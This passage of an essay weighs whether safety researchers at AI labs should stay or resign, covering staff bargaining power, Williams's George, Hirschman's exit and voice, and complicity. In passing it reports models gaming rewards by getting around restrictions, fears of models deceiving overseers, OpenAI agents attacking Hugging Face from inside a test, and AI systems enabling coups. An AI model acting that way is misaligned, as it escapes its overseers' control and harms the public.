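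Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, seems to be part of the problem. A more capable model can be better at earning rewards in ways its trainers didn't intend, including by getting around its restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports one researcher's fear that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully" and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Multiple employees also worried that their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were and would choose profit over safety.

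Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some staff believed they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. A chief executive who wants to continue can therefore truthfully say that some of her own experts support her. The sources were anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, so nobody outside the companies can judge which group is right.

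Neither company's published reply dismissed the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and it had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, which supports this claim. If employees win only a delayed release, the company may still be free to use the model for its own research.

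Six days after the report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its staff may have influenced that decision, but the only public sign of this is the order of events. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

### Should researchers have this much influence?

Wiblin argues that staff should object more often and more loudly, and sometimes resign in public, while journalists, independent experts and campaigners add pressure from outside. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear that staff will see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also thinks AI is moving too fast for people to rely on new laws arriving in time.

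Wiblin's main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately. Under it, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have cancelled most of the main state safety laws. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin says the changes announced so far would still not let states halt dangerous training, and he urges Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure.

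This supports his case for public outrage better than his case for pressure from staff, since the concession followed criticism from outsiders. It also shows that a company can avoid objections from its employees without punishing anyone, by not showing them a proposal.

Policymakers complain that staff pressure makes the companies unreliable. A company that opposes a bill in spring and supports it in autumn is hard to negotiate with, and its researchers may not accept an agreement its executives sign. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer a leader in driving policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The first source may dislike the direction of OpenAI's changes more than their number, since the administration has resisted regulation. But an official who wanted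 strict rules would also need to know whose word to trust. Companies could reduce this problem by consulting staff before taking a position.

A deeper objection is that nobody elected these researchers. They are a small, well-paid group, and most people affected by AI have no say in what they demand. Nobody elected Brockman or Amodei either, so the objection doesn't favour leaving decisions to executives. Its strength also depends on what the staff are asking for. When Google's employees refused to help with a military programme, an elected government remained free to find another contractor. "Pacing the Frontier" called for the government to act, which would give elected politicians more of the decision. The objection would be much stronger if the scientists at every leading lab agreed to block a policy that Congress had passed.

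Staff power can also work against safety. OpenAI's employees used it in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back. Researchers with millions of dollars in shares could one day threaten to leave because their company wants to pause for longer than they would like. Wiblin's argument depends on most researchers continuing to care about the risks, and on their managers believing that they do.

### If AI does the work

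All of this influence depends on companies needing their researchers. Suppose that AI takes over half of the work of Ruth and her colleagues, so that each departure costs the company $25 million instead of $50 million. If eight people still threaten to leave, refusing them costs $200 million instead of $400 million. That is now less than the $300 million cost of the delay, so the company releases the model on time.

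*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a broader version of this argument. Anyone who wants to seize power illegitimately has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need their cooperation. The paper is mainly about coups, including ones led by the heads of AI companies, but executives with no such plans could also find obedient software more convenient than a researcher who asks for another month of testing.

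Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The company measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work. Its definition of leading includes work that people still supervise, and a quarter of the work may be much more or less than a quarter of the value. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could manage without a quarter of its researchers. But such a rapid rise, if it is anywhere near accurate, suggests that employees' present bargaining power may not last.

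Automation could make some people harder to replace for a while. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but only six people can tell when a training run is going wrong, the company needs those six. They could insist on safety measures that hundreds of their colleagues could no longer get. But the company could guard against this by choosing six people who are unlikely to object.

Davidson and his colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. This could replace part of the check that people provide when they refuse to help, but the company would control the training, and outsiders would need a way to inspect the result. Researchers who still have bargaining power could ask for such inspections, or for legal protection when they talk to outside evaluators. If either became law, the company would still have to comply after it no longer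 needed those researchers.

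## When is it right to stay, and when to leave?

A company that can easily replace Ruth has little reason to listen to her. It would also lose little if she left, so people at AI labs often treat being replaceable as a reason to stay. They say that if the company will fill the job anyway, it may as well go to someone who worries about the risks.

### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams tested this argument in 1973 with the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George is in poor health and has small children, and the whole family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the post will exist regardless, and that if George turns it down,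 it will go to a man with no such scruples, who would push the research faster.

If only results matter, George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. The case for staying at an AI lab can be stronger. George could help only by working more slowly than his rival, while a safety researcher can help by doing her job well, and she may need to be inside the lab to do it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by a career-advice nonprofit, points out that insiders have stronger models, more computing power and more information. Since the review's last substantial revision, in August 2024, METR's evaluators have started working inside Anthropic, so outsiders can now do some work that used to require a job there.

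Williams thought George could rightly refuse. If only results count, George is as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself, and Williams rejected that. He still thought results could matter. In his companion example, soldiers are about to kill 20 prisoners, and a traveller called Jim can save 19 of them by shooting the other himself. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. A researcher who believes her work makes a catastrophe much less likely is in some ways closer to Jim than to George, though she is relying on a forecast, whereas Jim can see the people he would save.

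Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Somebody probably would have, since several people independently worked out the main method for training neural networks. But few researchers stuck with neural networks through the decades when they were unfashionable, so without him the work might have taken years longer. That delay would matter if the world needs more time to make AI safe.

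80,000 Hours also considers replaceability a weak excuse for harmful work. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs can't find enough good people, so an extra recruit probably gets more work done. The same facts count in favour of staying in a useful safety job, because the company would struggle to find someone as good. So Ruth has to decide whether her work is worth doing before she asks who would replace her.

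### A sum for staying or leaving

Ruth can write the comparison as a sum:

> gain from leaving = (replacement's work − her own work) + effect of a public departure − influence lost

Suppose her main job is to find serious faults in models before release. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

- She finds 10 faults and thinks a replacement would find 9.
- She thinks a public resignation has a 10% chance of forcing the company to adopt stricter tests, which would catch another 20 faults. That is worth 2 faults on average.
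- If she stays, she thinks she has a 30% chance of persuading the company to make a smaller reform that would catch another 10. By leaving, she would lose influence worth 3.

The gain from leaving is (9 − 10) + 2 − 3 = −2, so she should stay. But she isn't sure of any of these estimates, so the next table changes one at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Estimate | In the example | Range she thinks possible | Gain from leaving |
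|---|---|---|---|
| Faults a replacement would find | 9 | 7 to 10 | −4 to −1 |
| Chance that a public departure brings stricter tests | 10% | 1% to 30% | −3.8 to +2 |
| Chance of winning a reform if she stays | 30% | 40% to 5% | −3 to +0.5 |

The replacement's ability never changes the answer here, though George's colleague based his whole argument on it. Leaving the post empty or giving it to someone who approved every release would matter more. The effect of a public departure matters most because Ruth knows least about it.

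Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how large that effect can be. Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Coxon's announcement had 140 million views within about a day. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger report that some AI workers that week urged senior executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff it was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* calls Coxon the tipping point for a wider change in what people were willing to say. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many of those people, and several other public resignations in 2026 changed little that outsiders could see, so Ruth would be foolish to base her estimate on the industry's most famous resignation.

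Her influence is the easiest estimate to inflate. She enjoys thinking that people listen to her, her colleagues have no reason to correct her, and a high figure gives her a reason to keep her job. Her record can only partly correct the estimate. Suppose she has proposed one reform a year for three years and lost each time. That would happen 34% of the time if her yearly chance of success were 30%, and 86% of the time if it were 5%. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she should now put her chance at about 12%. Her influence is then worth 1.2 faults instead of 3, and the gain from leaving rises from −2 to −0.2, which makes her case for staying much weaker but leaves the choice almost tied.

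The sum also leaves out what Ruth would do next. If she joined an outside evaluator and found four faults a year there, the original example's gain from leaving would rise from −2 to +2. 80,000 Hours lists nonprofits, universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute among the alternatives. It notes that government bodies have trouble recruiting because they can't match the labs' pay, so Ruth might be harder to replace at one of them than in her present job.

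### What happens to the people who stay behind

When Ruth leaves, her old colleagues have to go on arguing without her. Albert Hirschman, the economist who described exit and voice, became interested in this problem after seeing how badly Nigeria's railways were run despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The railways could also rely on public money, so losing customers put little pressure on them to improve. Hirschman thought state schools could decline in the same way if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

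At an AI lab, the people most worried about safety may be the first to leave. Suppose five of the nine members of Ruth's committee want outside testing before each release. The two who care most resign, and the company replaces them with people who don't think it's necessary. The committee now opposes outside testing by six votes to three, though nobody has changed their mind. The three who still want it may then conclude that they can't achieve anything either.

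Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because it keeps people from leaving right away and gives them time to try to change things, but it can also keep them too long. Managers take complaints more seriously when the person complaining could leave, so an employee who would never resign loses some of her influence.

Hirschman saw a particular difficulty with leaving an organisation whose product affects everyone. A parent who moves her child to a private school still lives among people whom the state schools have educated badly. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an AI lab doesn't escape the risk from its models. She may therefore feel she has to stay to prevent the worst, and Hirschman noticed that this feeling can grow stronger as the organisation gets worse, much as in James Thomson's effectiveness trap.

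The reaction to Coxon's resignation doesn't fit the railway example very well. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to Isaac and Conger, and another said he had only repeated what they had all been saying. His departure seems to have made some of those who stayed more willing to speak, at least for a while. The railways' customers left one by one without explaining why, whereas Coxon told his colleagues that many of them shared his fears, and two senior researchers publicly agreed with part of what he said. A resignation is probably more likely to weaken voice when it is quiet, or when the person leaving was the only one who would object.

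### Arguments that don't depend on results

Some people think Ruth should leave even if staying would do more good, because she would be taking part in something wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved more than a thousand aircraft and killed tens of thousands of people. Hardly any single crew changed the number who died, because the city would have burned without it. Kutz argues that each airman is still accountable for what they did together, because he intentionally did his part in it. On this view, Ruth can't excuse herself by saying someone else would have taken her place.

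Ruth's best reply is that the airmen meant to bomb Dresden, while nobody at her company means to cause a catastrophe, and her job is to prevent one. That is persuasive if her tests can stop a release. If the company releases the model whatever she finds, her main contribution may be a reassuring report that helps sell it. Even useful safety research can speed up a risky project. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them easier to control, but 80,000 Hours notes that it also arguably sped up the whole field.

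In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They assess it by how bad the wrong is, how much a person's contribution matters to it, how freely and knowingly she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They hold that complicity always counts against an act, but that other considerations may outweigh it.

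Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the people who had carried out the killing controlled the camps and diverted food and medicine to rebuild their forces. The French section of MSF left by the end of that year to avoid helping them. Other sections stayed months longer because the refugees, many of them children, still needed doctors. Lepora and Goodin's approach explains why both choices were defensible and why those who stayed could still regret what their aid made possible.

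The objection to this approach is that Ruth has to do the sum again, using estimates she would like to skew in her own favour. But the approach does affect what she owes if she stays. Accepting that she is partly complicit gives her a reason to keep objecting and to put right what she can, rather than relax in the belief that she has simply done the right thing.

Ruth may also feel that her part is too small to matter. In a 1980 article on government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. People often blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, but both answers excuse most of the people involved. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they did and by what they knew or should have known. He didn't accept "somebody else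 would have done it" as a general excuse.

Suppose 60 people helped release a model that hadn't had enough testing. An engineer prepared the data, Ruth shortened the tests, a lawyer checked the announcement, and each of them can blame the other 59. The best defence for most of them is that they couldn't have known about the missing tests or done anything about them. That may be true of the lawyer, and it would be unfair to blame her as much as the executive who set the release date. But Ruth knew about the missing tests, and even if she couldn't have stopped the release, she could have made sure that the person who decided knew what had been left out.

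These arguments don't show that everyone should leave, but they rule out some ways of staying, such as knowingly signing a misleading test report to keep one's influence for later. No plausible estimate of Ruth's future influence would make signing worthwhile, partly because people would stop trusting her reports.

### How people in the debate decide

Joe Carlsmith, who had spent about seven years studying AI risks for a charitable funder, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser and better-coordinated world wouldn't let any company try to build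 it yet.

He joined partly because he thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading lab can study dangerous models, share what it learns and press for regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he warned that one also has to consider what the company's staff would do instead.

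His decision didn't depend on that judgement, because he also knew people who seemed to be doing good safety work inside organisations he considered more harmful. He wrote that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever her organisation is already doing. If that is harmful, she needs a specific reason to think that her own work counteracts it. Whether she has such a reason is a more useful question for Ruth than whether the company is good, because she can answer it from her own job.

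Carlsmith was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business. This seriously weakens the case for joining, since the most important decisions may be the ones that would hurt the business. Three months after he joined, the company dropped its promise to pause, but that same week it also refused the Pentagon's terms. Its record since he joined supports both his hopes and his doubts.

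Before he started at Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval for what he wrote about his work there, but could otherwise write freely if he made clear he was speaking for himself. If he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would take that as a strong reason to leave, and he can check that fairly easily. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but he doesn't explain in his essay how to tell when.

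When a reader asked why he was willing to take shares, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept them for now and reconsider later, partly so he could give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family. He deserves credit for admitting the selfish reasons, but the shares may be worth far more by the time he reconsiders, which could make the conflict of interest worse.

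80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated". It thinks some safety and security jobs at AI labs are among the most useful anywhere, even at a company that is making things worse overall. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including those in sales and recruitment, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. It also says that people who join should keep friends outside the labs and be able to afford to quit. The nonprofit discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

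According to the review, the work suits people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. That is sensible, but hard to apply to oneself. Students in the Amsterdam experiment, for example, overestimated their own willingness to object.

80,000 Hours' recent advice is more urgent. In October 2026 Rob Wiblin told lab staff to ask whether their project was their best opportunity to delay AI that improves itself, or to stop it from going badly wrong. If it wasn't, they should "move immediately", according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive*. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, argues that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. If Rodriguez is right, Ruth can't spend three more years finding out how much influence she has. But urgency often makes people think less carefully, and it can make staying for one more important launch seem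 as necessary as leaving.

Other critics want people to leave AI companies regardless of their role. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines it as the view that employees who worry about AI should quit even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its rivals. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks the outcome may depend on worried people inside the companies, and that the campaign will have led them to quit.

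The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. The results of such resignations have varied too much for that to be obvious. But he is right that the people who stay have to justify staying. An engineer who makes models more capable shouldn't defend her job merely by saying that nobody has proved it harmful.

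In practice the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, as Mowshowitz says. 80,000 Hours' *Bonus*, a podcast episode, describes him as against working at AI companies except in some safety roles, and 80,000 Hours advises against most of the other roles too. Both would tell someone who trains larger models and thinks this is dangerous that she should probably do something else. They disagree mostly about people like Ruth. Her case for staying is good if her work has changed what the company releases and she could still refuse to approve a release. If she can't name anything it has changed, she is relying on her estimate of her own influence, which is the easiest one to exaggerate.

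### Between staying and leaving

Ruth can stay at the company but refuse a particular task, such as designing a model whose reasoning people can't read. That keeps her from doing something she thinks is wrong, but her manager may give the work to a colleague or dismiss her. Her refusal will have more effect if her colleagues refuse too.

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on Alexander's blog, proposes that researchers refuse such work together. American labour law protects two or more employees who act jointly over their working conditions, even without a formal union. Many safety questions are also about working conditions, including how safety teams are staffed and how whistleblowers are protected. Employees who strike over other questions lose the protection against dismissal, so they would have to rely on being hard to replace. The law also generally excludes managers and supervisors,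 who may have the most influence over a launch.

Staff at two labs could also agree not to build a dangerous design. Isaac and Conger report that executives who want to slow down together worry that competition law forbids it. According to the proposal, agreements between unions attract less scrutiny, though its own example may be close to the limits of the law, so anyone considering this should ask a lawyer first.

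Changing teams is often the best option for someone who makes models more capable and would rather make them safer. The company can no longer use her skill for work she thinks is harmful, and she keeps her salary and her knowledge of its systems. But she needs to check what the new job involves. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs that reduce catastrophic risks to try for other roles instead, and it warns that a job can change after someone takes it. She could ask what the new team has stopped or delayed in the past year, and who can overrule it.

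Ruth could also threaten to resign unless the company changes something specific. She should do this only if she is ready to leave, because the company may treat the threat as a resignation and end her job at once, as Google did when Timnit Gebru set conditions for staying. If Ruth is thinking of disclosing wrongdoing, she should get advice before she complains internally, because a company that later discovers a leak may first suspect whoever complained. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers confidential legal advice and can help them explain a resignation to the press.

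Taking leave gives Ruth time to think without a launch to prepare for. Before she goes, she could write down what she thinks of the company and what would make her return. If she feels very differently after two months away, and nothing at the company has changed, working there was probably affecting her judgement. She shouldn't spend the whole time among the company's fiercest critics, who would put pressure on her too. She should check what happens to her shares, because a grant may stop vesting during a long absence. She should also set a date for her decision before she leaves, or she may come back simply because her leave has run out.
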